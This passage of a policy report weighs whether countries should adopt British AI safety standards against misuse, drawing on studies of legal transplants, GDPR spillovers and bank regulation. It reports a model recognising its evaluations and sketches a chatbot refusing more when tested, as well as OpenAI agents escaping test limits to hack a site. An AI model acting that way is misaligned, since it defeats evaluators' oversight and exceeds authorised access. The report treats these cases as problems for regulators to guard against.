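Grok is unusual for different reasons. It posted its images in public, where journalists and researchers could count them, whereas nudification apps deliver theirs privately. It also belongs to one of the world's most famous businessmen, so X faced more public pressure than most nudification services do. The table follows both kinds of misuse through the four steps from adoption to less misuse.

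| Step | Sexual image abuse | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| A government adopts a rule | It makes creating or requesting the images a crime and gives platforms duties | It sets security requirements for hospitals, public bodies and important companies |
| Someone implements it | One regulator tests services and threatens fines | Thousands of organisations update and monitor their systems |
| Companies change their conduct | Many restrict or withdraw the service, often in that country only | Developers can close accounts, but have no control over downloaded models |
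| Misuse falls | Probably among casual users, less among determined ones | Fewer attacks succeed, though attackers may try just as often |

With sexual images, a regulator can concentrate on a few popular services, and companies have repeatedly changed what they offer in countries that threatened them. Most of the doubt is about the last step. The British offence is a sensible model for a country with no relevant offence, provided that the government also covers private chatbots and pays for someone to check what the services do.

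With cyberattacks, the doubt begins at the second step, because the organisations that most need to change are the potential victims. A country with limited money would probably prevent more harm by helping its hospitals install updates than by setting up an institute to test frontier models.

The two cases also need different measures of success. Suppose attempted cyberattacks on a country rise from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, while better security cuts the share that succeed from 10% to 3%. Successful attacks then fall from 100 to 60. Burnham's figure for reported attacks in November does not separate attempts from successes. To find out whether British security standards were working, a government would have to count attempted and successful attacks separately, starting before it adopted the standards.

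## Statistical studies: borrowed law, spillovers and regulatory havens

Researchers have measured the effects of rules spreading across borders in commercial law, finance and data protection, where this has happened for much longer than in AI. Countries that adopted foreign law without adapting it, or without already being familiar with it, ended up with weaker legal institutions. A British code for investors spread around the world but did little to change how shareholders voted overall. When EU privacy law took effect, websites it did not cover cut back on services that can track visitors, but only for a few months. Banks moved money to countries with looser rules, mainly those with strong legal protection for lenders. These studies show where borrowed rules tend to fail, but not how much a British AI standard would reduce misuse.

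### The transplant effect

In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) asked why some countries have effective courts and honest officials while others, with laws that look just as good on paper, do not. They compared ten countries that had developed their legal systems largely by themselves with 39 that had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

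The researchers then divided the 39 countries by how the law had arrived. They classed 11 as "receptive" because these had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or because their people already knew its basic principles. Japan studied several foreign systems, drafted codes modelled on French law, and finally adopted a civil code based mainly on German law that left room for local custom. Australia and Canada counted as receptive because British settlers had brought English law with them. Colombia, one of the 28 "unreceptive" countries, copied a Spanish commercial code almost blindly and made its few changes without understanding how they would affect business.

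To measure how well the law worked, Berkowitz and his co-authors combined five survey ratings from 1980–95, including the efficiency of the courts and the absence of corruption. They used regression to separate the effect of how a country received its law from the effects of its legal family (English, French, German or Scandinavian) and its membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Unreceptive countries scored 70% of a standard deviation lower, and 87% lower when the ratings came from 1997–98. Receptive countries did about as well as those that wrote their own law. Belonging to the French family lowered the 1980–95 score by 48% of a standard deviation.

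Berkowitz and colleagues called this the transplant effect and attributed it to weak demand for the law. If people do not understand a law or see its use, they do not bring cases under it, so judges get little practice and nobody presses the government to pay for better courts.

The sample is small, and the researchers sorted the countries by hand. The two groups also differ in wealth: 18 of the 21 countries that wrote their own law or received borrowed law well belonged to the OECD, compared with 4 of the 28 unreceptive ones. The regression adjusts for OECD membership, but with so few rich unreceptive countries it cannot fully separate the effect of a bad transplant from the effect of poverty. The main result held when the researchers reclassified disputed cases such as Mexico, Spain and the United States.

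The 70% figure does not apply to an AI security code, which is much smaller than a legal system, but the explanation probably does. California's trouble with British wording on children's "best interests" fits it well. Based on their results, Berkowitz and colleagues advised countries to borrow from one with a similar legal heritage, or else to spend heavily on information and training before adopting the law. Being a former British colony is not enough, because the people on whom Britain imposed its law were often unfamiliar with it. A ministry would be acting more like Japan than Colombia if it tried out a British AI code on a few local companies, rewrote what they couldn't follow and trained its inspectors.

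### A British code for investors

Stewardship codes are a closer match for British AI standards, because both are mostly voluntary sets of principles. The codes set out how pension funds, insurers and other large investors should monitor the companies they own shares in, when they should challenge managers and how they should report their votes. Britain introduced its code in 2010, after the financial crisis, and revised it in 2012.

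Katelouzou and Siems (2020), in *The Global Diffusion of Stewardship Codes*, ran 41 codes and earlier statements of principles through plagiarism-detection software to find out how much other countries had copied. The software searched for identical strings of at least four words. The table shows the largest overlaps between a British code and one from another issuer.

| British version | Later code | Matching words | Share of the later code |
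|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | European fund managers' association, 2011 | 561 | 31% |
| 2012 | Malaysia, 2014 | 501 | 17% |
| 2002 | Canada, 2005 | 382 | 34% |
| 2012 | Hong Kong, 2016 | 372 | 17% |
| 2012 | India's insurance regulator, 2017 | 284 | 29% |

The British code of 2012 was at the centre of the network, closest to codes from Asian countries with English-style law. Codes from international investor bodies also influenced other countries, so Britain was not the only source.

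The copies often left out the more confrontational parts. Britain's 2012 code told investors to set out when they would escalate a dispute with a company and to act together with other investors where appropriate. Katelouzou and Siems found that 17 of the 41 codes contained no form of the word "escalate" and 18 contained no form of "collective". Some of these codes were older than the 2012 version, so they could not have dropped anything from it. But Malaysia's code was newer and shared more text with it than any other, and it did not mention escalation. A word count also misses codes that express the same idea in other words. Even so, a government copying an AI code could similarly keep the principles on transparency and drop the ones on testing.

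Similar wording also isn't evidence of similar practice. Puchniak and Katelouzou wrote of a "mirage of global uniformity", and Katelouzou and Siems noted that Kenyan institutional investors had not signed up to the stewardship code Kenya published in 2017.

In 2018 an official review led by Sir John Kingman concluded that the original British code was not effective in practice. Britain replaced it with a version, in force from 2020, that asks investors to report their actions and the results as well as their policies. The new text has so little in common with the other codes that it no longer connects to the network. Countries that copied the 2012 code were left with a model Britain had abandoned. The same could happen to countries that adopt British AI guidance, which dates faster, unless they also plan for updates.

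In *The Global Influence of Stewardship Codes on Shareholder Voting and Corporate Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Trang Nguyen and Charles Wang of Harvard Business School examined shareholder votes in nine jurisdictions that adopted stewardship codes between 2014 and 2017. They reported no significant change in voting overall, but shareholders became more likely to oppose managers in contested votes at companies that had few American institutional investors. This change seems to have come from American funds rather than local investors. The funds bought shares in more companies in the adopting countries and brought their own voting habits with them.

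The codes therefore worked partly by showing foreign investors that a government took corporate governance seriously, which attracted some of them. This is a real benefit, but the codes were supposed to get existing investors to do their job better. The main weakness of the evidence is that countries often adopted a code alongside other reforms. Japan's code was part of a wider programme to open up its economy, so American funds may have been responding to the programme instead of the code.

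A country that adopts a British AI standard could see a similar pattern. Careful developers might enter its market because the standard reassures them, which would make the average chatbot there safer even though existing companies had changed nothing. People who misuse AI could keep using the old products. Researchers would need to follow the same companies before and after adoption to distinguish improvements at existing companies from the arrival of safer ones.

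### Websites beyond the reach of EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It applies to websites based in the EU and to foreign websites that serve people there. It does not apply to foreign websites whose visitors are all outside the EU, so any change on such a site would be a de facto effect.

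*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed 110,706 websites from a year before May 2018 to six months after. When opened, a web page usually contacts other companies' servers to load adverts, videos or visitor statistics. These third parties can use the contact to collect personal data, and those that place a cookie on the visitor's device can recognise that device later. The researchers counted the third parties each site contacted and estimated the sudden change in May 2018, after allowing for the trends before and after it.

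| Website based in | Visitors in | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in third parties contacted | Change in those placing cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Sites outside the law's reach therefore changed a little under a third as much as sites fully inside it. But by November 2018, sites in the last row were contacting far more third parties than just before the law took effect. Their cookie use had also returned to its earlier level by October, while sites covered by the GDPR kept theirs lower. Cookie use then fell in all four groups, possibly because Apple's browser and Firefox had begun blocking some cookies.

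The study has no proper control group because the GDPR could affect websites almost anywhere, and Peukert and colleagues acknowledged that this makes strong causal claims difficult. They checked whether Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke two months earlier, could explain the result, and found that contacts with Facebook's servers fell much more when the GDPR took effect than after the scandal. They also had to infer visitors' locations from clues such as a site's language and web address. If they put some sites with European visitors in the last row by mistake, the true spillover was smaller than 2.2%.

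Less popular websites accounted for most of the change. As a side effect, the law increased Google's market share, because its competitors lost more business than Google did. A demanding AI standard might likewise push small companies towards the largest model providers. That could make misuse easier to monitor, since fewer companies would need to cooperate, but a flaw in one provider's safeguards would then affect more people.

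Researchers have also looked for spillovers in privacy policies, and two studies of American companies seem to disagree. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, compared the policies on companies' American and European websites by hand and found that 75% of the companies used the same policy on both. They attributed the spillover to the cost of running different standards within one company. Frankenreiter (2022) tracked the policies of almost 700 webpages and found that most American online services treated American and European consumers differently.

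Both studies can be right, because a company can publish one policy worldwide that gives only EU residents the right to have their data erased. A researcher who compares documents would call this uniform treatment, but one who compares rights would not. Both studies also rely on what companies promised, and a company may treat people better or worse than its policy says.

Developers could do the same with AI. A safety policy that reads the same in London and Lagos might promise local testing only "where the law requires it", so a researcher would have to send the same harmful requests from both cities to see whether the safeguards differ. Frankenreiter warned in ProMarket that when companies apply one country's rule everywhere to save money, they do so whether or not the rule is good, and could extend censorship for the same reason they extend privacy rights.

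The GDPR had a small, short-lived effect outside its legal reach, despite a large market and heavy fines. A country that wants the protection of British AI codes therefore shouldn't count on spillovers to provide it, except through repairs to the models themselves.

### Do banks move to looser rules?

Worries about AI havens have a precedent in banking, where regulators have long feared that strict rules drive business abroad. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) tested this using three worldwide surveys of bank regulation and data on the loans and investments that banks from 26 countries held in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. They used regression to compare how fast these holdings grew under different rules, controlling for distance, language, income and fixed differences between countries.

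Money flowed towards countries with looser rules. Other things being equal, holdings grew about 2.25 percentage points a year faster in the country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities than in the country with the most, a large difference given average growth of 2.9%. Holdings abroad also grew faster when capital rules at home were stricter. In separate data on 301 large banks, those from strictly regulated countries were more likely to have subsidiaries in countries with lighter rules.

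But banks also want their loans repaid, and Houston and colleagues found that loose rules attracted much less money where the law protected property and creditors poorly. In their analysis of total inflows, moving from the strictest rules on banks' activities to the loosest added 2.6 percentage points to annual growth, while a one-standard-deviation improvement in creditors' rights added about 6.

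The direction of cause is uncertain, because a government may loosen its rules after foreign money arrives or tighten them when it leaves. The researchers tried to address this by using factors such as latitude and ethnic diversity to predict regulation. The method works only if, after accounting for the other controls, these factors affect bank lending through regulation alone, which is hard to believe for either factor. The surveys also mostly describe rules as written, and a country with strict rules but few inspectors may be a haven in practice.

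Research on bank takeovers suggests a less alarming interpretation. Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, studied 916 cross-border deals and found that buyers tended to come from more strongly regulated countries than the banks they bought. Share prices responded better to a deal when the buyer's home rules were stricter. Karolyi concluded that some forms of regulatory arbitrage may not be a cause for concern. A well-supervised buyer might improve a badly run bank. But shareholders can also gain from risks that taxpayers end up paying for, so a rising share price doesn't prove that the banking system became safer.

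The banking results are most useful for understanding large AI developers. These developers need reliable courts, electricity and customers, so a lack of AI rules alone is unlikely to attract them to a poor country. Rich countries with weak rules and good institutions are more plausible havens. The results offer little reassurance about criminals, who may prefer a country where the courts barely work.

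### Why AI is harder to study

Researchers could apply some of these methods to AI quite easily. They could use the plagiarism software to measure how much of a national AI code came from Britain, the EU or the United States. But Serbia would score close to 100% for its routine publication of the European AI security standard, and a study that counted this as full adoption would probably find little effect.

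Investment and product launches are also easier to count than victims of misuse. Peukert and colleagues cited research finding that the GDPR made it harder for European firms to attract investment, reduced the number of new mobile apps and led AI start-ups to divert resources to compliance. Other work they cited found no effect on how internet networks connect, and higher sales for companies whose customers had agreed to share data. Similar studies of AI rules could measure their cost to business but not their effect on misuse, because investment might fall whether a rule is useful or pointless. If a developer delays a chatbot in one country, misuse of it there may fall for a few months simply because few people can use it.

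Misuse itself is much harder to count. Two well-known collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, rely heavily on news reports. They help identify what kinds of harm occur, but using them to compare countries or years is risky. A voice-cloning scam in Leeds is more likely to make the news, in a language many researchers read, than the same scam in Lusaka. Victims of sexual image abuse often don't want publicity.

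Adopting a standard can also change the share of incidents that journalists report. Suppose a country has 200 incidents in the year before adoption and journalists report 10% of them, so a database records 20. After adoption the true number falls to 160, but the new rules have increased press interest in AI misuse and journalists now report 15%. The database records 24, a 20% rise, even though incidents fell by 20%.

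Incident counts also don't reflect the size of each incident. A database might enter all of Grok's sexualised images as one incident and a single fake photo of a politician as another. A standard that prevented only the first would do far more good than a drop of one incident suggests. Mandatory reports to a regulator avoid some of these problems, but they usually begin when the law takes effect, so there is no earlier data to compare them with.

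The European AI security standard is also less than a year old, so there has been little time to measure its effects. A country that began applying it in July 2026 would probably have recorded more cyberattacks in October whether or not the standard worked.

When few countries adopt a standard, even good data can provide only limited evidence of its effect. Suppose one country adopts a standard and 19 similar countries do not. If the standard has no effect and adoption is unrelated to trends in misuse, the adopter still has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest fall in misuse. The largest fall would therefore only just meet the 5% threshold that researchers conventionally use, and the second-largest would miss it.

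### A study that could measure the effect

A good study would start with one specific requirement and one kind of harm. For example, several governments might require popular chatbots to pass a British-style test of their safeguards against fraud, in local languages, before companies can offer them to the public. Researchers would compare fraud in these countries with fraud in similar countries that had not adopted the requirement, before and after it took effect. Economists call this difference-in-differences:

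effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

Suppose surveys find that 20 in every 1,000 adults lost money to an AI-assisted scam in the year before adoption, among both adopters and non-adopters. Two years later the figure is 26 among adopters and 30 among non-adopters. The effect is (26 − 20) − (30 − 20) = −4, or four fewer victims per 1,000 adults. A before-and-after comparison of adopters alone would show a rise of six, as if the requirement had made fraud worse.

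Surveys would be better than press reports because they also reach victims who told nobody. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of four per 1,000, researchers would need to survey about 46,000 people in each group before and after adoption, even if they ignored shocks that affect everyone in a country at once. This is realistic mainly if governments add a few questions to crime surveys they already run. Victims may not know whether a scammer used AI, so the surveys should ask about all fraud and record how it happened.

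The comparison is fair only if fraud would have followed similar paths in both groups without the requirement. Governments often act after a scandal, when the number of victims is unusually high and might have fallen anyway. At least two years of earlier figures would help show whether the two groups' fraud trends were already similar. The countries should also be alike in income, internet use and quality of courts. The work on legal transplants suggests also recording how each government adopted the requirement, including whether it adapted the text and trained inspectors.

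Benefits that spill over to non-adopting countries would make the study underestimate the requirement's effect. If the requirement protected four in every 1,000 adults from scams in adopting countries and three in every 1,000 elsewhere, the study would find a difference of only one in 1,000. Displacement would have the opposite effect, because scammers who turned to victims in non-adopting countries would make the requirement look more effective than it is.

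Researchers could partly correct for both by testing the products themselves. Every few months, testers in both groups of countries would send the same requests for scam messages to the same chatbots, through ordinary local accounts. If the safeguards improved everywhere at once, the improvement probably had little to do with where a user lived. The testers should include new products and open-weight models, to see whether fraudsters had easy alternatives. Comparing distant non-adopters with those that neighbour an adopter and share its language would help to reveal displacement, since fraudsters can most easily reuse a script in another country when it needs no translation.

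The governments and researchers should publish the plan before adoption, with the main measure and the date of the first result. Otherwise a ministry that found no change in fraud could report a different figure that had improved.

A single country could also test a standard's effect without waiting for others. If a government wanted its 400 public hospitals to follow the European AI security standard, it could draw lots to decide which 200 received money and training in the first year. Hired testers would try to hijack the AI systems of all 400. A national wave of attacks would hit both groups alike, so it would not distort the comparison, and 400 hospitals would give a much more precise answer than a handful of countries. The government could give the other 200 the same support a year later, so none would lose out permanently. The trial would measure only attacks on AI systems, so measuring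 the effect on scams would still require the comparison between countries.

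## Judgements of officials and analysts: which standard to adopt and at what cost

Nobody has measured whether British AI standards reduce misuse abroad, so a government deciding now has to rely largely on expert judgement. Analysts who favour the British approach mostly praise AISI's testers. Sceptics point to Britain's lack of binding rules and its dependence on American companies. A country can act on both views by adopting British test methods and basing its legal duties on rules from elsewhere.

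### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 to agree to the Manchester Compact in November 2027. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office listed four "guardrails" for it. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

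Only the last guardrail mentions misuse directly, although incident reports and outside checks could also help reduce it. If a developer reported that a gang had used its chatbot to imitate a bank, for example, banks in other countries could warn their customers. But the guardrails are aims rather than standards, because they do not define an incident or set a deadline for developers to report one. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is more precise, since it would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

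AISI has promised to publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14–15 December. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 2 December that the details had not yet been published. Britain's first task at the G20 will be to secure agreement on technical standards for developing advanced AI, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. The obstacles include American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements within the British government and a very tight timetable.

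Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who brought rich countries together to tighten financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Brown could point to damage that every G20 member had already felt. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that an AI crisis could also lead to lasting international agreement if governments prepare by drafting treaty frameworks and agreeing which risks are unacceptable. On this view, Britain should draft the Compact even if G20 leaders may refuse to sign it in 2027, so that a text is ready after a serious incident.

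The timetable is slow compared with the technology. If open-weight models keep catching up as quickly as AISI estimated, anyone will be able to download models as good at hacking as today's best well before November 2027.

Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, but his office did not say how many staff would be available and for how long, or who would pay. The Budget's extra £500 million is for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A government that wants to accept the offer should first ask how many weeks of a tester's time it would get.

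### Ten principles from Dumfries House

A second British initiative deals with companies directly. In September King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland, and on 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, the charity that ran the later talks, published ten principles. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes the aim as AI that serves human dignity and benefits societies.

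Reports differ on how firmly the companies have committed. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse described Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. But in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, Faisal (2026) wrote that the principles are voluntary and have no list of signatories or means of enforcement. People from these companies and Amazon helped to agree the text, which is a weaker commitment than a company's signature.

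The pledges that companies made in Seoul in 2024 were more demanding than the Dumfries House Principles, because outsiders could count how many signatories had published the policies they promised. No such count is possible for the Principles. They may help Britain keep developers talking, but another country would gain very little from adopting them.

### AISI's warning and today's standards

On 29 November AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to Prime Minister Burnham. The government released it the next day under the name of the AI Security Institute (2026). As Faisal reported, they said there were "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe.

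De Zoete and Burnikell worried most that AI is taking over AI research. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Progress could therefore speed up while people become less able to check it. De Zoete and Burnikell stressed that they were highly uncertain about this.

The letter is mostly about keeping control of AI, but it also matters for misuse. A chatbot that refuses to write a scam message is behaving as its developer intends. If nobody can guarantee that AI will behave as intended, developers can't guarantee such refusals.

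Testing is also becoming less reliable. When AISI evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. Suppose a country requires chatbots to refuse 95% of scam requests in an official test. A chatbot recognises 85% of the test requests and refuses 99% of those, but refuses only 80% of the rest. (All these figures except the 85% are invented.) It passes with a score of about 96% (0.85 × 99% + 0.15 × 80%), yet it helps real fraudsters with one request in five.

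*Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) compares AISI's work to crash-testing cars. Emissions tests may be a closer comparison. In 2015 American regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official tests and cut pollution only during them. Regulators kept the official tests but added checks on the road. An AI regulator could likewise send some of its test requests through ordinary customer accounts, at random times and in the style of real users.

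Duties to report incidents, keep records or give testers access will probably remain useful when models change, but specific test questions and pass marks may be obsolete within a year. A country adopting British standards should therefore put the duties in law and leave the tests to guidance that its regulator can update quickly.

### The case for Britain

Supporters of the British standards first cite the trust placed in AISI. According to CEPA, AISI was the only organisation outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, and it published its evaluation within a week. In a commentary published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Cavanaugh and Singer also credited AISI with bringing together more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report. More than 30 governments nominated members of the report's advisory panel. Cavanaugh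 and Singer added that Britain's industry for checking AI systems employs over 12,500 people, so a foreign government could hire some of this expertise.

CEPA's commentary also argues that companies will have to repeat much of the same work if every government designs its own tests. Japan already leads a safety project for the G7, the EU has its AI Act, and a United Nations panel has issued its own principles. Kenddrick Chan and Chris Alden of the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank warned of a larger split, in which competing systems led by the G7 and China could divide standards and disrupt AI supply chains. A small country that uses existing British tests at least avoids adding to this fragmentation.

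Burnham believes that Britain could bring the two sides together, and has called it an "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Chatham House agrees in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain can lead on preventing a loss of control over AI, but only if the United States and China take part.

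These are mainly arguments for having Britain test models and host negotiations. They provide little evidence on whether a country that copies a British code will have fewer victims of fraud. Adopting the standards also doesn't give a country early access to models.

### The case against

Herbie Bradley, a Cambridge doctoral student who helped to set up AISI, told CEPA he was sceptical that any single outside evaluator could set global standards. Different risks take different skills to evaluate. METR, for example, specialises in testing what models can do on their own, and the London company Apollo Research in testing whether they deceive people. A country that relied only on AISI would miss some of this work.

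British policy also changes. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it created a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. This favoured a country worried about fraud over one that wanted help with AI systems that unfairly refuse people loans, and neither had a say in the decision. The same week, Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which dozens of countries had endorsed.

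Some British politicians doubt that the voluntary system is enough even for Britain. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing a public research agency. The agency does not write AI safety standards, but foreign governments need to believe that Britain's advice is independent of the companies it tests.

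Dependence on the United States is the hardest weakness to fix. Cavanaugh and Singer were favourable to AISI but thought it unclear on what terms Britain would have access to the most advanced American and Chinese AI. Bradley described AISI's partnership with the US government as "very robust", which is hard to reconcile with the White House's request in September that developers withhold new models from AISI. None of the four companies that CEPA lists as sharing models with AISI before release is Chinese.

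In June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set AI rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). They have an interest in rules they can help to write, and Britain could join such a coalition. But three of the companies AISI most needs would apparently prefer the US to lead rather than Britain.

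Britain's lack of binding law weakens the case for copying its rules but barely affects the case for using its tests. The dependence on Washington matters most to a government that expects AISI to warn it about new models, and hardly at all to one that wants free software for testing products already on sale.

### What else a country could adopt

The table compares the British offer with the main alternatives.

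| Source | Legal force | Misuse it mainly addresses | Access to models | Main cost to an adopting country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's tests and codes | Voluntary | Cyberattacks and biological misuse, with some work on fraud | Early access for AISI, none for the adopting country | Local testers |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Act binding, code voluntary | Severe risks from leading models, plus harmful uses in particular sectors | EU officials can demand it | A regulator with engineers and lawyers |
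| California's SB 53 | Binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Catastrophes | No right to test | Enforcement against foreign companies |
| American federal testing | Voluntary | Threats to national security | Early access for American officials | Some tests are secret, so others cannot copy them |
| Singapore's tools | Voluntary | Whatever the tester chooses | Mostly products already available | Local testers |
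| Chinese rules | Binding for public services in mainland China | Illegal content and unlabelled AI content | Officials assess some services before launch | A large staff to review services |
| A national mix | The country decides | The country decides | Depends on developers or local law | Drafting and coordination |

The EU's rules are the most complete, but a country that copied them would not have as large a market as the EU, so a large developer might leave rather than comply. A small country may do better to copy the duties the EU places on banks, hospitals and employers, because those operating within its borders cannot leave as easily.

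Using SB 53, California's AI safety law, costs a foreign regulator less than copying it. A regulator in Nairobi can read the safety frameworks that developers publish under the law for free. If a developer's framework promises to test each model's hacking ability, the regulator can ask for the results. But SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Most scams and all but the most extreme cyberattacks fall far below that threshold.

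The Trump administration also hoped the world would follow its lead on AI, while its own officials disagreed about strategy, according to *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026). CEPA noted that some American testing has used a classified process since June. Secrecy keeps dangerous material from attackers, but foreign testers cannot repeat a secret test or judge whether it suits their own country. They can still use NIST's public guidance.

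Singapore may be the most practical alternative for a government with few testers and no AI law, because its institute has experience testing in many languages. A government can use Singapore's Moonshot software alongside AISI's Inspect, so it does not have to choose between the two countries.

China has required security assessments for some public chatbots since 2023 and labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. The labels could reduce some deception, though a fraudster can remove them. The assessments also enforce political censorship, which many governments would not want to copy.

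A country can combine the best parts of different systems, but those parts may be inconsistent. An AI-assisted attack that permanently damaged one hospital's systems could count as a serious incident under the EU's rules but be too small to count under California's. A country that copied one rule's definition and the other's reporting form would confuse companies and collect figures it could not compare with anyone else's. Its lawyers should settle a few basic definitions before it borrows any rules.

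### What adoption would cost Kenya

Kenya is a founding member of the Network, has data protection and cybercrime laws, and relies heavily on mobile payments. Suppose it set up a team to test chatbots for scams in Swahili. The costs below are invented, but they show which parts of the work are expensive.

The team writes 600 scam requests and sends each one to ten chatbots five times, collecting 30,000 answers. Software grades them all, and Swahili speakers check one in ten. At three minutes per answer, the checking takes 150 hours. Repeating the test every three months would take 600 hours of checking a year, about a third of one person's working time.

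It takes many more people to design the requests, investigate new scams, deal with companies and advise banks. A team of 12 at £40,000 each, including equipment, would cost £480,000 a year, or 0.7% of AISI's £66 million. Kenya could probably fund this, perhaps with help from a donor, but may have more trouble finding the people. If only 60 people in the country have the right skills, the team would employ a fifth of them, and some would come from banks and police units that already fight fraud.

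If AI-assisted scams cost Kenyans £50 million a year, the team would have to reduce the losses by about 1% to pay for itself. Many scammers would switch to another tool, which would make even this small reduction harder to achieve. A net reduction of 1.2% would save £600,000, enough to cover the team but not another £300,000 for enforcement. The team would therefore have to do more than report weaknesses to developers, and warning people about new scams might well be its most valuable work.

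Enforcement would be easiest against companies that need a Kenyan licence. The central bank could require a bank or mobile payment company to pass a test before connecting a chatbot to customers' accounts. A foreign developer might ignore a fine, so the team would have to rely on persuasion or bad publicity. Publishing detailed results could show scammers which chatbot to use, so the team should first give the developer time to respond.

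Kenyan priorities would also differ from Britain's. The team could study scams in Swahili and in Sheng, a slang common among young people in Nairobi. It would add little by studying biological weapons or the automation of AI research, which AISI already studies.

Kenya would have little control over later changes to what it adopted. Britain can rewrite its own codes without consulting anyone abroad, and European national bodies vote on changes to the European AI security standard. Kenya is not a G20 member, so it would be formally represented on the Manchester Compact through the African Union, which is a member. In the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), South Africa's AI task force recognised the need for "meaningful participation of all nations" in shaping AI. Kenya has more say in the Network and in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where its standards body can vote.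 A British method would carry less risk for Kenya if either group controlled it than if only Britain did.

### National sovereignty and the G20

G20 ministers have already agreed to a position that seems to conflict with the Compact. On 2 September 2026, after meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, they called on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. They also affirmed that consumers will decide which AI models suit them best through competition in a free market.

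That last point does not hold for misuse, because fraudsters are consumers too and their victims have no part in the choice. Neither the statement nor the accompanying principles mention misuse.

American pressure partly shaped the wording. Before the meeting, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that Washington would urge members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Canada planned to argue for more balance between innovation and public safety. The G20 cannot compel any country to act, but Stan pointed out that governments cite its agreed language when they make decisions at home. Opponents of the Compact can now cite the words on sovereignty.

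The ministers nevertheless left room for much of what Britain is offering. In the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), they supported international standards, voluntary cooperation and help in building expertise. They also recommended governing new technologies through existing regulators where possible, as Britain does with AI at home. So the G20 has endorsed the part of the British approach that does the least to stop criminals. A Compact under which national institutes share tests would fit these principles, but a new international inspectorate would not.

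A country can adopt a foreign standard without giving up control. The ministers favoured standards based on outcomes, which let companies reach the same goal by different technical means. A shared standard might require a chatbot to reliably refuse to help with fraud in the main local languages. Kenya could then test chatbots in Swahili and Indonesia could test them in Indonesian, each using scams its own police had seen. A developer could comply by retraining its model or adding a filter.

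But adapting a standard takes expertise that many adopting countries lack, and it makes results more difficult to compare. If Kenya requires a chatbot to refuse 95% of scam requests and Indonesia requires 90% on a harder test, neither can safely accept the other's approval. They could keep a common set of, say, 200 translated requests for comparison and add as many local ones as they liked.

Governments also need to decide what happens when the original standard changes. A law can refer to one dated edition, which keeps the country in control of its own rules but may leave them outdated. Or it can refer to whichever edition is current, which keeps the rules up to date but lets a foreign committee change the country's law. For AI, where a test can become obsolete in months, a sensible compromise is to name a dated edition and require the regulator to accept, amend or reject each new one within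 six months.
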